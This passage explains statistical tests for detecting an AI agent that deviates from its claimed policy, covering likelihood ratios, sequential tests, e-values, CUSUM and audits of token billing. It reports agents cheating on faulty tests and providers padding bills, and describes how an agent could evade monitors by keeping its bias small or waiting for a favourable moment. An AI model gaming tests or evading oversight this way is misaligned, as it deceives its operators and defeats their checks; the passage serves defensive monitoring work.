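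Vaid arranged some of the agents in networks of 256, where each agent could see the latest code of six neighbours. One planted agent in each network cheated in every round. 44% of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those with none.

If we used those two figures as base rates for the purchasing agent, the probability of deviation after one purchase from C would be about 80% for an agent with a cheating neighbour and 9% for one without. The log entry and the likelihood ratio are the same in both cases. The table adds results from Vaid's other experiments with the same model.

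| Agents in Vaid's experiments | Share that cheated | Probability of deviation after one purchase from C |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In a network, no cheating neighbour | 2% | 9% |
| Working alone | 7% | 27% |
| In a team, told that code passing the tests is accepted | 33% | 71% |
| In a network, with a cheating neighbour | 44% | 80% |
| In a team, after seeing an accepted cheat | 94% | 99% |

These percentages show that a base rate can depend heavily on an agent's circumstances, even when the model stays the same. It can also go out of date quickly, as it did in the networks where the honest agents posted no warnings. There, the share of cheats on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. But the percentages are not evidence about real purchasing agents, because gaming a faulty test is a different kind of misconduct from steering orders to a supplier, and the experimenter deliberately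 put the first cheat into most of the experiments. Vaid leaves open how often a first cheat arises in deployed groups of agents.

Some groups in the study never cheated. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it had seen a teammate's accepted cheat, and all 3,055 agents in the networks followed the rule on a second problem. Setting their base rate to zero would be a mistake, because zero odds stay at zero whatever one multiplies them by, so no log could be evidence against such an agent. If the 84 cases were independent, a true cheating rate as high as 3.5% would still produce no cheating in all 84 one time in 20.

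### Which agents are comparable?

The purchasing agent belongs to many groups. It runs on a particular model, works for a particular operator, buys parts, and may exchange messages with other agents. Each group could have its own rate of deviation, and the reference-class problem is that probability theory has no rule for choosing which rate to use.

Meester and colleagues describe a version of this problem in the de Berk case. Elffers had allowed for the possibility that chance might have cast suspicion on any of the 27 nurses on de Berk's ward, but he could equally have considered every nurse in the hospital or in the Netherlands. They compare this to a lottery, where we can ask how likely it was that somebody in the winner's street would win, or somebody in the same city, and neither question is uniquely correct.

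One answer is to make the group as similar to the individual as possible. Dawid thought the cot-death rate should reflect all the characteristics of Clark's case, not only the three risk factors in the study that the prosecution relied on. But narrow groups contain few cases. In his rough reconstruction, the rate for families like Clark's might have been based on only four deaths, and the true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.04 to 0.32 per 1,000 births. An agent's group can shrink even faster, because requiring the same model, instructions, suppliers and neighbours may exclude every case except the agent itself.

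The choice of group is also open to manipulation, because an operator will prefer "agents working alone" and an accuser will prefer "agents in contact with a cheat". It helps to choose the group before opening the log, using features known to predict deviation. These features need not be causes, so it doesn't matter here whether the neighbour's cheating caused the agent to deviate. Whether it is fair to hold a neighbour's conduct against an agent is a separate question. But the group must not be "agents that have bought from C", because the likelihood ratio already includes that purchase and using it again in the base rate would count it twice.

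### Should experts leave the base rate out?

Perhaps the expert should avoid this argument. Meester and colleagues mention a school of statisticians who would report only the likelihood ratio. Bayes' rule makes it easy to leave the prior odds to whoever decides the case, because the ratio and the prior odds are separate factors. The expert has studied the log, but the decision-maker has also heard about payments, changed settings and the operator's explanation, and so can better judge how likely deviation was before taking the log into account. Green and colleagues similarly want expert witnesses to inform the court without telling it how to decide.

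A drawback of the proposal is that a ratio is hard to interpret without a base rate. Meester and colleagues reproduce a verbal scale on which any ratio between 1 and 100 means that the evidence is "slightly more likely" if the accusation is true. The scale would use those same words for a ratio of 99 whether the agent's base rate of deviation was 44%, which would make deviation about 99% likely, or 0.1%, which would make it about 9% likely.

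Leaving out the base rate doesn't remove all the judgement either. Meester and colleagues, using only the data from de Berk's second hospital, got a ratio of about 91 when they estimated the normal rate of incidents from the other nurses' shifts, and about 25 when they included her shifts too.

A better report would give the ratio, the resulting probability for several base rates, and the source of each base rate. The person deciding could reject all of those base rates and still see how much the probability depends on the choice. This only helps if a person makes the decision. If a firm's software automatically suspends any agent whose likelihood ratio reaches 100, nobody supplies a base rate. With one deviating agent in 1,000, an agent suspended at exactly that ratio would have a 91% chance of being honest.

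## How can evidence from many actions be combined without raising the false-accusation rate?

The likelihood ratios for independent rounds multiply. Each purchase from C has a ratio of 5, each from A about 0.956 and each from B 1. A log of 100 tied rounds with four purchases from C, 87 from A and nine from B therefore has a combined ratio of about 12. With seven purchases from C, 84 from A and nine from B, the combined ratio is about 1,700.

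It is harder to decide how high the ratio should be before the firm accuses the agent. The right threshold depends on how often the firm checks the log, because every check gives an honest agent another chance to look guilty.

### One look at a log of fixed length

Suppose the firm looks at the data only once, after exactly 100 tied rounds. The best test accuses the agent whenever the likelihood ratio exceeds some cutoff. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other test with the same false-accusation rate catches the suspected deviation more often.

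To see why, think of the permitted false-accusation rate as a budget. The firm has to list the logs that would lead to an accusation. Each log on the list uses up budget equal to its probability under the claimed policy, and it raises the chance of catching a deviating agent by its probability under the suspected policy. The likelihood ratio is therefore the benefit per unit of budget, and the firm should start with the highest ratios and work down until the budget runs out. (If the last log doesn't quite fit, the best test accuses at random when that log comes up.)

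The firm could keep the false-accusation rate below 0.001 by setting the cutoff at 200, which means accusing the agent if it bought from C at least six times. An honest agent does so in about one log in 1,900, and the suspected agent does so in 38% of logs, so the firm would still miss the deviation 62% of the time. But with a single round and the same limit on false accusations, it could not accuse anybody without randomising.

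### Looking again and again

Most firms would want to test an agent more than once. But running the fixed-length test after every round and accusing the agent at the first significant result pushes the false-accusation rate above its limit. Gluud and Thorlund (2025), in *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, recount how McPherson explained this problem to doctors running clinical trials. Testing accumulating data ten times, each at the 5% level, raises the overall false-positive rate to nearly 20%. Using a level of 1.07% for each test brings the rate back to 5%, but only if the researchers planned ten tests in advance.

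Suppose the firm counts the purchases from C after every tied round and accuses the agent if the p-value is 0.05 or less. One purchase from C in the first five rounds is enough for an accusation, as are two in the first 35 or three in the first 82. An honest agent has an 11% chance of being accused by round 100, and that chance approaches 100% as the log grows. The statistician Francis Anscombe called this kind of repeated testing "sampling to a foregone conclusion". It is also common in science. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) cites an anonymous survey of over 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted deciding whether to collect more data after checking whether their results were significant.

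With a long enough log, a test at the 5% level can lead to an accusation even when the likelihood ratio strongly favours the agent. After 10,000 tied rounds, the threshold for accusation would be about 118 purchases from C. That is far closer to the 100 expected under the claimed policy than to the 500 expected under the suspected one, and the likelihood ratio favours the claimed policy by more than 200 nats. This happens because the test keeps its false-accusation rate at 5% however long the log is, so the ratio needed for an accusation falls as the log grows. A firm that wants to keep checking should hold the required ratio fixed instead.

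### Wald's two boundaries

The statistician Abraham Wald designed a test of this kind in April 1943, according to *Testing randomness* (2019), and published it as *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945). His sequential probability ratio test works as follows:

1. Start the running ratio at 1.
2. After each tied round, multiply it by the likelihood ratio for that round's purchase.
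3. If the result is at or above an upper boundary, stop and accuse the agent. If it is at or below a lower boundary, stop and clear the agent. Otherwise, wait for the next round.

Let α be the permitted false-accusation rate and β the permitted rate of missed deviations. Wald's boundaries are

upper boundary = (1 − β) / α

lower boundary = β / (1 − α)

With α = 0.001 and β = 0.05, they come to 950 and about 0.05.

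*The sequential probability ratio test* (2003), lecture notes from MIT, gives a short derivation of these formulas. Every log that ends in an accusation is at least 950 times as probable under the suspected policy as under the claimed one. Adding up the probabilities of all such logs shows that the test is at least 950 times as likely to accuse a deviating agent as an honest one. The probability of accusing a deviating agent is at most 1, so the probability of accusing an honest one is at most 1/950, and slightly less if the test sometimes misses the deviation. The same argument for logs that end in clearance gives the lower boundary.

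The firm clears the purchasing agent after 66 purchases from A if there are none from C. One purchase from C raises that number to 102. The firm needs at least five purchases from C to accuse the agent, and five are enough only if no more than 26 purchases from A come before the fifth. The 100-round log with seven purchases from C would lead to an accusation, unless it began with a run of purchases from A long enough for the firm to have already cleared the agent.

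Wald's formulas assume that the ratio lands exactly on a boundary. Here it usually jumps past the upper one, because the purchase that triggers an accusation multiplies the ratio by 5 and could take it from just under 950 to almost 4,750. Fischer and Ramdas (2024), in *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot*, explain that with Wald's boundaries one of the two error rates can slightly exceed its limit. For the purchasing agent, the false-accusation rate could be as high as 0.00105, though the jumps may lower it to as little as 0.0002. Boundaries of 1/α and β, or 1,000 and 0.05, guarantee that both rates stay within their limits. Fischer and Ramdas also show how to reduce the waste from these jumps by increasing each round's factor as much as the limit allows.

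Wald's test is also fast. Wald and Wolfowitz (1948) proved in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test* that no test with equal or lower error rates needs fewer observations on average, whether the agent is honest or deviating. Even a test that took longer to catch deviating agents could not clear honest ones sooner on average without raising an error rate.

The theorem applies only when the draws are independent and come from the same distribution, and when there are exactly two fully specified policies. It doesn't apply if the accuser is comparing 1% with 5% and the agent really sends 3% of its tied orders to C. *On the Sequential Test and Distributed Detection* (2026) notes that a likelihood-ratio test with two fixed boundaries is generally not optimal when the observations are dependent. According to *Change, dependence, and discovery* (2025), a review of the statistician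 T. L. Lai's work, Lai showed in 1981 that the test can still come close to optimal as the permitted error rates shrink, provided that the average evidence per observation converges quickly enough.

A bigger drawback of Wald's test for monitoring an agent is that it ends when it clears the agent. This makes sense for a batch of goods, whose quality won't change after inspection, but an agent that keeps working could start to deviate the day after the firm clears it.

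### Keeping the test open

The firm can remove the lower boundary and keep only the upper one. The agent then never gets a final clearance, but the firm can keep checking for as long as it likes. If the threshold is 1/α, the chance that an honest agent ever reaches it is at most α, whereas with repeated p-values an honest agent is accused sooner or later.

The proof starts with a single tied round. If the agent is honest, the round multiplies the running ratio by 0.86/0.90 with probability 0.90, by 1 with probability 0.09 and by 5 with probability 0.01. The expected factor is

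0.90 × (0.86/0.90) + 0.09 × 1 + 0.01 × 5 = 0.86 + 0.09 + 0.05 = 1

The claimed probabilities cancel, leaving the suspected ones, which add up to 1. This works for any suspected policy that allows only actions possible under the claimed one. So if the agent is following its claimed policy, the expected value of the ratio after the next round equals its current value. Such a process is called a martingale.

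Suppose the firm freezes the ratio as soon as it reaches 1/α, and otherwise lets it run until some round N. Neither the steps nor the freezing changes the expected value, so it is still 1 at round N. Let P be the probability that the firm has frozen the ratio by then. In those cases the ratio is at least 1/α, and in all others it is at least 0, so its expected value is at least P/α. Since the expected value is 1, P can't be greater than α. This is true for every N, so the chance of ever reaching the threshold is also at most α.

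This result is Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939. It makes the procedure an anytime-valid test, meaning that its false-accusation rate stays at or below α however often the firm looks and whenever it stops. For α = 0.001, the threshold is 1,000, so the log with a ratio of about 1,700 is enough for an accusation and the log with a ratio of 12 is not.

The running ratio is an e-value, a nonnegative measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 if the agent is honest. By Markov's inequality, a single e-value for an honest agent reaches 1/α with probability at most α. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) describes Ville's inequality as the extension of Markov's to all times at once.

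This freedom requires a high threshold. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) calls 1/α potentially crude, because the true false-accusation rate can be well below α. A firm that commits to stopping by a certain round can use a lower threshold, but it may lose the guarantee if it continues past that round. If it resets the ratio to 1 every January, an honest agent faces a new risk of false accusation of up to 0.1% each year.

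### Betting against the claimed policy

Ramdas and colleagues explain e-values as bets. Suppose the accuser starts with one dollar and bets on each tied round before it happens. The odds come from the claimed policy, so a winning $1 bet returns about $1.11 on A, $11.11 on B and $100 on C. If the agent follows that policy, the odds are fair and no betting strategy makes money on average.

An accuser who believes the suspected policy bets 86 cents of each dollar on A, 9 cents on B and 5 cents on C. The 86 cents become about 96 cents if the agent buys from A, the 9 cents become $1 if it buys from B, and the 5 cents become $5 if it buys from C. These payoffs are the likelihood ratios for the three purchases, so if the accuser starts with one dollar and bets everything again each round, the running total equals the running likelihood ratio. By Ville's inequality, somebody betting at fair odds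 has at most one chance in 1,000 of ever turning one dollar into $1,000.

The accuser puts a lot of money on A, even though only the bet on C makes a profit, because splitting the money according to the suspected policy maximises the expected logarithm of the winnings. This makes the total grow fastest in the long run if the suspicion is correct. A dollar on C would then return $5 on average, so putting everything on C, which Ramdas and colleagues call "betting the farm", would maximise the expected winnings. But the accuser would lose everything the first time the agent bought from somebody else, and would have no money left to bet on later purchases, so none of those could count as evidence.

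The accuser may change the bets from round to round, or stop and resume later, as long as each bet is placed before the purchase it concerns. Fitting the suspected policy to the log it will be tested on breaks this rule, because it amounts to betting after the purchases. A firm that keeps to one test may accuse the agent because the ratio once reached 1,000, even if it has fallen since. But *Two ways game-theoretic probability can improve data analysis* (2023) points out that Ville's inequality does not by itself justify citing that earlier peak and also changing the experiment or the bets afterwards. A firm that changes its bets must continue with the money it currently has.

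### When the form of the deviation is unknown

Often the firm suspects favouritism without knowing which supplier benefits. It can then split its starting dollar, betting 50 cents according to the policy that favours C and 50 cents according to one that favours B, say with probabilities of 0.86 for A, 0.13 for B and 0.01 for C. The total it holds afterwards is the average of the two likelihood ratios, which statisticians call a mixture. This is still an e-value, because averaging two fair bets gives another fair bet.

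For the log with seven purchases from C, the ratio for favouring C is about 1,700 and the ratio for favouring B is about 0.6. The average is about 860, which falls short of the 1,000 needed for an accusation. The firm would have accused the agent if it had suspected only that the agent favoured C, but now it has to wait for more evidence. Averaging can lower the ratio only so far. With two equally weighted suspicions, the average is never less than half the better ratio. With 50, it is never less than a fiftieth, which lowers the log of the ratio by at most 3.9 nats.

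Averaging often weakens the evidence much less when the suspicions are similar. Suppose the firm is sure that C is the favourite but doesn't know whether it gets 3%, 5% or 10% of the tied orders, always at A's expense. The same log gives ratios of about 330, 1,700 and 1,400. Their average is about 1,160, which is enough for an accusation.

The guarantee on the false-accusation rate fails if the firm picks the largest of several ratios after seeing the log, because an honest agent then has more chances to look guilty by luck. It also fails if the firm multiplies the ratios for different suspicions, because they come from the same purchases and the evidence would count more than once. The firm should average ratios for different bets on the same rounds and multiply only those from separate rounds. It must also choose the weights for the average before it sees the log. The weights only divide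 the stake among the bets, so they needn't match how common each form of favouritism is.

Alternatively, the firm can learn the suspected policy as it goes, by estimating C's share from the earlier rounds before each new bet. This plug-in method keeps the guarantee because each estimate uses only past purchases. The estimates need smoothing, though. If the first ten purchases were all from A, an unsmoothed estimate would give C a probability of zero, and the next purchase from C would leave the firm with nothing to bet.

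### Agents in changing situations

Real agents rarely face the same situation every time. Gauthier and colleagues designed their compliance test for agents whose circumstances, or "states", change, partly because of the agents' own actions. In each round, the test multiplies the running product by a likelihood ratio calculated from the action probabilities for the agent's current state.

For example, suppose that when A is short of stock, the claimed policy chooses A with probability 0.50, B with 0.40 and C with 0.10, and the suspected policy moves four percentage points from A to C as before. A purchase from C then has a ratio of 0.14/0.10, or 1.4. An auditor who overlooked the shortage would multiply the running total by 5 instead. An honest agent's total would then grow by an average of 38% in each such round, and the auditor would soon accuse the agent even though it was responding to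 the shortage as its operator said it would.

With the right probabilities, the expected factor for an honest agent is 1 in every state, so the running product is still a martingale. The firm doesn't need to know how one state leads to another. An order to C may well change the chance of a shortage at A next week, but once the order has gone out, that chance is the same under both policies, so it cancels. Gauthier and colleagues prove that the probability of an honest agent's product ever reaching b is at most 1/b. With n agents under watch, the chance that any honest one reaches b is at most n/b, so a firm with many agents needs to reconsider its threshold.

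The suspected policy may also be partly unknown. In one experiment, Gauthier and colleagues simulated a predator that was supposed to move at random on a 10 × 10 grid but sometimes chased its prey. The monitor had a description of chasing but not its frequency, so it averaged the likelihood ratios over a range of possible frequencies. The test does, however, need the claimed policy's exact probabilities. An operator could supply these for a few lines of code that break ties between suppliers, but supplying them for everything a language model might do would be much harder.

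The auditor can also choose which situations to examine. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) uses e-values for audits in which the results so far determine what to test next. A firm that saw C doing suspiciously well at the end of the month could therefore arrange more tied offers then and keep updating the same running ratio.

*E-valuator* (2025) applies a similar test to the steps an AI agent takes during a task, but it tests whether the agent will fail rather than whether it is following a claimed policy. After each step, a second model called a verifier scores the work so far. The running ratio is the probability of those scores in a failing run divided by their probability in a successful one, and an alarm goes off when it reaches 1/α. The exact probabilities are unknown, so the software estimates them from earlier runs. *Online Safety Monitoring for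 LLMs* (2026) points out that this weakens the guarantee, which then holds only with high probability over the choice of earlier runs.

### Testing without naming an alternative

*Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?* (Albrecht and Ramamoorthy, 2019) tests a claimed policy without comparing it with another one. The method is meant for an agent that has a theory of how a second agent behaves and needs to know when to abandon that theory.

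Their program simulates sequences of actions from the theory and compares them with the real one. It scores how well each sequence fits the theory, for example by comparing the probabilities of the chosen actions with those of the most probable ones, and estimates how much the simulated sequences' scores vary. It rejects the theory if the real sequence's score would be unusual among them, which in the experiments meant a p-value below 0.01.

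Albrecht and Ramamoorthy simulated 1,000 interactions of 10,000 steps each, between agents that chose their actions from randomly generated probabilities. The theory was correct in half of the interactions. With most scoring methods, the program reached the right verdict at nearly every step. The main exception was a score that compared how often each action occurred with how often the theory predicted it. The random probabilities changed at every step and averaged out over time, so wrong and correct theories received nearly the same score.

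The program did less well at rejecting wrong theories about agents that adapted to each other. Some of these agents followed decision trees, and if the other agent never triggered a certain branch, the program could not determine what was on it. Results improved when the other agent acted at random and so triggered more branches. The purchasing agent could escape detection in the same way if it favoured C only in orders above a certain size and no such order ever came up. Neither a likelihood ratio nor any other test could detect this deviation, because the situation in which it occurs would never have arisen.

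A more serious problem for accusations is that the program recomputes its p-value as the interaction goes on. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy report the average share of steps with a correct verdict, but an honest agent with correct verdicts at 99% of 10,000 steps has still been wrongly rejected 100 times. Wrong rejections do little harm if the program is only choosing which theory to use next, because it can switch theories a moment later. A firm that suspends an agent at the first rejection needs to know what share of honest agents are ever rejected, and their results don't show this. Their mathematical guarantee is also only asymptotic, so it provides little assurance for short logs.

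### Auditing token bills

Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2025), in *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models*, built an anytime-valid test for a more specific accusation, that a provider has overstated how many tokens a model used. Providers usually charge by the token, and a model can produce the same text from different sequences of tokens. A provider could report that the model wrote "Morocco" in three tokens when it used one, and the customer would see the same word. One report of a long sequence doesn't prove misreporting, because a model that samples its tokens will sometimes produce one.

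The auditor in their scheme sends the provider randomly chosen prompts and has access to the model's token probabilities. For each answer, the auditor estimates how many tokens the model would use on average to write that exact text, and subtracts this estimate from the billed number to get the difference E. The auditor then multiplies a running total, which starts at 1, by 1 + λE, where λ is a small positive number that sets the size of the bet. If the provider is honest, E is zero on average and the running total is a martingale. The auditor accuses the provider when the total passes 1/α, which is 20 for the 5% limit they used.

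The total is a bet that the bills are too long on average, rather than a likelihood ratio between two policies the auditor has written down, so the auditor needn't guess how the provider pads them. But λ must be small enough to keep 1 + λE from going negative when a bill is unusually short. Artola Velasco and colleagues chose λ by checking 400 honest answers and leaving a margin, which worked in their experiments but doesn't rule out a more extreme answer later.

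They tested the audit on simulated providers of three small models, from the Llama, Gemma and Ministral families. They audited each honest provider 150 times, using up to 100 answers per audit, and no audit ended in an accusation. They attribute this to Ville's inequality being conservative. The dishonest providers split up to three tokens per answer, either at random or only when the result would look plausible for that model. The audit caught them within about 70 answers, although detection time varied more with the plausible splits.

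Nobody has yet reported using this audit on a real provider. It would need the provider's cooperation or a legal order, since companies with proprietary models don't normally give outsiders their token probabilities. Artola Velasco and colleagues suggest the EU's AI Act could help, because it lets market surveillance authorities demand the source code of high-risk systems in some circumstances. The audit can also use bills that customers have saved, so it might still catch a provider that stopped padding when it heard about the investigation.

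## How many actions does it take to detect a deviation?

Suppose the purchasing agent really sends 5% of its tied orders to C. A firm that accuses it when the running likelihood ratio reaches 1,000 will need about 170 tied rounds on average. This number depends mainly on how much evidence an average action provides, which falls quickly as the deviation gets smaller.

### Evidence per action

In logarithms, the likelihood ratios for purchases from A, B and C are −0.0455, 0 and 1.609 nats. Weighting each one by how often the suspected policy chooses that supplier gives the average change per round in the log of the running ratio:

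0.86 × (−0.0455) + 0.09 × 0 + 0.05 × 1.609 ≈ 0.0414 nats

This average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, of the suspected policy from the claimed one. For an actual policy q and a claimed policy p, the general formula is

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(a) ln[q(a)/p(a)]

where the sum runs over all the actions a. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if the two policies are identical.

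The firm accuses the agent when the log of the ratio reaches ln(1/α), which is 6.9 nats for a false-accusation rate of α = 0.001. At 0.0414 nats per round, this should take about

ln(1/α) / KL(q‖p) = 6.908 / 0.0414 ≈ 167 rounds

We can check this with Wald's identity. The log total rises by an average of 0.0414 nats per round, so subtracting 0.0414 after every round leaves a quantity whose average change is zero. The expected log total at the moment of accusation therefore equals 0.0414 times the expected number of rounds. The total at that point is at least 6.9 nats, and the last purchase from C may have carried it up to 1.6 nats higher. Dividing these limits by 0.0414 puts the true average between 167 and 206 rounds.

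About half of such agents would face an accusation within 150 rounds, but about one in ten would go more than 330 rounds without one. Making the threshold stricter by cutting α from 0.001 to 0.0001 adds only about 56 rounds to the average.

### Why small deviations take so long

The table shows what happens if C gets a smaller share, always at A's expense. It assumes the firm tests for the correct share with α = 0.001 and ignores the overshoot from the last purchase.

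| C's actual share | Divergence per round (nats) | Average rounds to detection | Extra orders for C by then |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 0.0414 | 167 | 7 |
| 3% | 0.0132 | 524 | 10 |
| 2% | 0.0039 | 1,763 | 18 |
| 1.1% | 0.000049 | 141,000 | 141 |

For small deviations, the detection time grows roughly as the inverse square of their size, so an agent that halves its bias lasts about four times as long. Gauthier and colleagues prove this for an agent that follows its claimed policy P most of the time and another policy Q with a small probability ε. The divergence is then approximately

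(ε²/2) × Σ [Q(a) − P(a)]² / P(a)

There is no term proportional to ε because probabilities add up to 1. Any probability the agent adds to one action must come from others, and the resulting gains and losses in evidence cancel to first order in ε.

Counting orders gives the same rule. Over n rounds, a bias of size ε produces extra orders in proportion to nε, while random variation in the number of orders grows in proportion to √n. The extra orders stand out only once nε is large compared with √n, which requires n to be large compared with 1/ε².

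The rule works well only if the change is small compared with the claimed probability of the favoured action. Halving C's extra share from 0.2 to 0.1 percentage points multiplies the detection time by 3.9. Halving it from 4 to 2 points multiplies the time by only 3.1, because both are large compared with C's claimed probability of 1%.

An agent can also be biased only occasionally. Suppose it favours C as strongly as before, but only on the last day of the month, which accounts for 1% of tied rounds. If the firm knows this, it can set the likelihood ratio to 1 in all the other rounds. The average divergence falls to 0.000414 nats, and detection takes about 16,700 rounds, of which 167 are informative.

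If the agent instead picks the biased 1% of rounds at random, and the log doesn't show which they are, the firm sees only that C's overall share has risen from 1% to 1.04%. Detection then takes about 865,000 rounds, roughly 50 times as many as when the firm knows which rounds to check.

Gauthier and colleagues' detection-time theorem covers agents whose situation changes from round to round. The expected detection time is at most (ln b + C) / KL, where b is the threshold, C is the largest change in the log ratio from one action, and KL is the divergence averaged over the situations the deviating agent meets. The proof assumes that earlier rounds don't help predict the next situation. If the same situation lasts for many rounds, detection can take longer than the bound. For example, an agent that favours option C only when option A is short of stock leaves no evidence until there is a shortage.

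### Honest and deviating agents produce evidence at different speeds

KL divergence is not symmetric, so swapping the two policies gives a different value, 0.0248 nats. This is the average evidence for honesty that an honest agent produces per round. Wald's two-sided test clears an agent when the likelihood ratio falls to about 0.05, or 3.0 nats in favour of honesty, so it clears an honest agent after about 120 rounds on average. Although a deviating agent produces more evidence per round, the firm clears an honest agent sooner than it accuses a deviating one because clearing requires less evidence in total.

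If an operator claims that C gets 5% of tied orders when it actually gets 1%, detecting the deviation at α = 0.001 takes about 278 rounds, compared with 167 when the claim is 1% and the actual share is 5%. The shortfall takes longer to detect because the evidence builds up slowly over many purchases from other sellers, whereas each order to C stands out when such orders should be rare.

This difference is greatest when one of the probabilities is zero. If the claimed policy never buys from C, the divergence is infinite and detection happens at the first purchase from C, which takes 20 rounds on average if C actually gets 5% of the orders. If the claimed policy gives C 1% of the orders and the agent never buys from it, detection takes about 690 rounds.

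### Could a better test be faster?

Not by much. *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests* (2025) gives a lower bound for every test that falsely accuses an honest agent with probability at most α and is certain to catch the deviating one eventually:

expected rounds × KL(q‖p) ≥ ln(1/α)

The proof relies on the fact that summarising data cannot increase the divergence between two explanations of it. For the full log up to the accusation, that divergence is the expected number of rounds times 0.0414 nats. The log can be summarised by whether the firm ever accuses the agent. An accusation has probability 1 if the agent is deviating and at most α if it is honest, so the summary's divergence is at least ln(1/α). The full log's divergence must be at least as large, so any such test needs at least 167 rounds on average.

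A similar limit applies when the length of the log is fixed in advance. If the firm accepts a fixed rate of missed deviations, the lowest possible false-accusation rate falls roughly as e^(−n × KL) over n rounds (the Chernoff–Stein lemma). This approximation applies to very long logs and understates the false-accusation rate for short ones. To catch the suspected agent 95% of the time with α = 0.001, a fixed-length test needs about 340 rounds, roughly twice the average for the test that can stop early.

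Pinsker's inequality limits how well any test can detect a deviation when the log contains little evidence. If D is the total divergence over the log, the probability of any event, including an accusation, differs between the actual and claimed policies by at most √(D/2). With a total divergence of 0.02 nats, a test's probability of accusing the deviating agent can exceed its probability of accusing an honest one by at most ten percentage points. A test that accuses 5% of honest agents therefore catches at most 15% of deviating ones.

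In general, no test can reliably detect a deviation whose total divergence stays small. More computing power or better statistics would not help, because the claimed and actual policies produce nearly the same distribution of logs.

An agent could exploit this by keeping the total at 0.02 nats, which would let it send C about two extra orders over 10,000 tied rounds, or about 20 over a million. The number of undetectable extra orders grows with the square root of the number of rounds, so over more rounds the firm loses more orders, though a smaller fraction of its orders overall.

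### Small divergence can still mean large harm

KL divergence measures how much the probabilities differ, regardless of the actions' consequences. Suppose the agent moves ten percentage points of its tied orders from A to B, whose parts are just as good and cost the same. The firm would detect the change in about 145 rounds, even though nobody is worse off.

Suppose the agent's claimed policy also has it pay a supplier in advance with probability 0.1% per round, but the actual probability is 0.2%. Detecting this takes about 17,900 rounds, by which point the agent has made about 18 extra advance payments. If the supplier never delivers, these payments could cost far more than all the misdirected orders in the table above.

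The table also shows that a smaller bias is more profitable before detection for somebody patient enough. The agent that gives C a 5% share diverts about seven orders on average before an accusation, while the one that gives it 1.1% diverts 141.

### What if the agent is honest at first?

So far we have assumed that the agent deviates from the first round. Suppose instead that it is honest for 10,000 tied rounds and then starts to favour C. By then its honest purchases have pushed the log ratio down to about −248 nats. The ratio now rises by 0.0414 nats per round, so a test running since the first round will need about 6,200 more rounds to reach the threshold.

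The British statistician E. S. Page proposed the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, as a remedy in 1954. The firm adds up the log ratios as before but resets the total to zero whenever it would become negative, so past honesty can't offset later misconduct. If the alarm sounds at 6.9 nats, the average delay after the change is at most 206 rounds, however long the agent has been honest.

Returning the total to zero leads to more false accusations, because each return gives an honest agent another chance to set off the alarm by bad luck. The alarm is therefore certain to sound eventually. For this reason, *Quickest Change Detection* (2012), a survey of the field, measures false alarms by the average time until one occurs, called the average run length. An alarm threshold of 6.9 nats guarantees an average run length of at least 1,000 rounds. For the purchasing agent it is roughly 60,000 rounds, because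 an honest agent's total stays at zero until the agent buys from C.

*Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, explains how he made the trade-off precise in 1971. He set a minimum average run length, then looked for the procedure that met it with the shortest worst-case delay. He showed that CUSUM comes close to the best possible delay when false alarms are rare, and George Moustakides later proved that it is exactly optimal by this criterion.

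Lorden's worst case is taken over both the time of the change and the observations before it. *A Numerical Approach to Performance Analysis of Quickest Change-Point Detection Procedures* (2009) points out that this suits a change whose timing depends on the observations. An example would be an agent that can see its own log and waits for a favourable moment to start cheating.

If a CUSUM test averages 60,000 rounds between false alarms, about 10% of honest agents would set one off within 6,000 rounds. With the open-ended likelihood-ratio test, at most 0.1% of honest agents are ever accused. A CUSUM alarm is therefore a better reason to inspect an agent's settings than to accuse it.

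A firm that wants to keep the lifetime guarantee can divide its initial one-dollar stake among tests that start in different rounds. It might give the test that starts in round j a fraction 1/[j(j + 1)] of the dollar, since these fractions add up to 1. If the agent starts deviating after 10,000 honest rounds, the test that starts at that point has only about one hundred-millionth of the dollar. It needs 18.4 extra nats of evidence to make up for this, so the average delay is about 610 rounds. That is slower than CUSUM but ten times faster than a single test that has run since the beginning.

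If the firm can assign probabilities to when a change will happen, it can instead limit the probability that an alarm comes before the change. *Quickest Change Detection Approach to Optimal Control in Markov Decision Processes* (2016) describes this method, which Albert Shiryaev developed, alongside CUSUM. Both methods detect a change sooner when the divergence is larger.

### Experiments with simulated players

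Gauthier and colleagues tested the inverse-square rule in a simulated game of soccer on a 5 × 4 grid. The attacker's claimed policy was close to a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Its actual policy mixed in timid play, which cut the probability of moving towards the goal by 90%. They ran five mixtures, with between 5% and 50% timid play, 150 times each and accused the attacker when the ratio reached 20.

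The average detection times followed the inverse-square curve. But Gauthier and colleagues had set the height of the curve to match the result for 50% timid play, so the experiment supports the predicted growth rate but provides little evidence about the constant. They also had to give every move a small positive probability under the claimed policy. Otherwise the attacker could have ended the test at once by making a move that the policy never allowed.

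The inverse-square pattern also appeared in their predator experiment, even though the monitor had to average over five possible chasing frequencies. If one of five equally weighted possibilities is correct, averaging over them raises their theorem's bound on detection time by ln 5 divided by the divergence. For the purchasing agent, the increase would be about 39 rounds.

One of their example runs shows how quickly a blatant deviation can be detected. The predator's policy put a 60% weight on chasing, and the ratio reached 30 after eight moves. Two moves later it had fallen below 5, so a monitor that checked only then would have seen much weaker evidence.

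### Providers that swap models part of the time

Companies that sell access to a language model can save money by secretly using a cheaper model to answer some requests. The size of the deviation is the share of answers that come from the cheaper model, and researchers have measured how often their tests detect the substitution.

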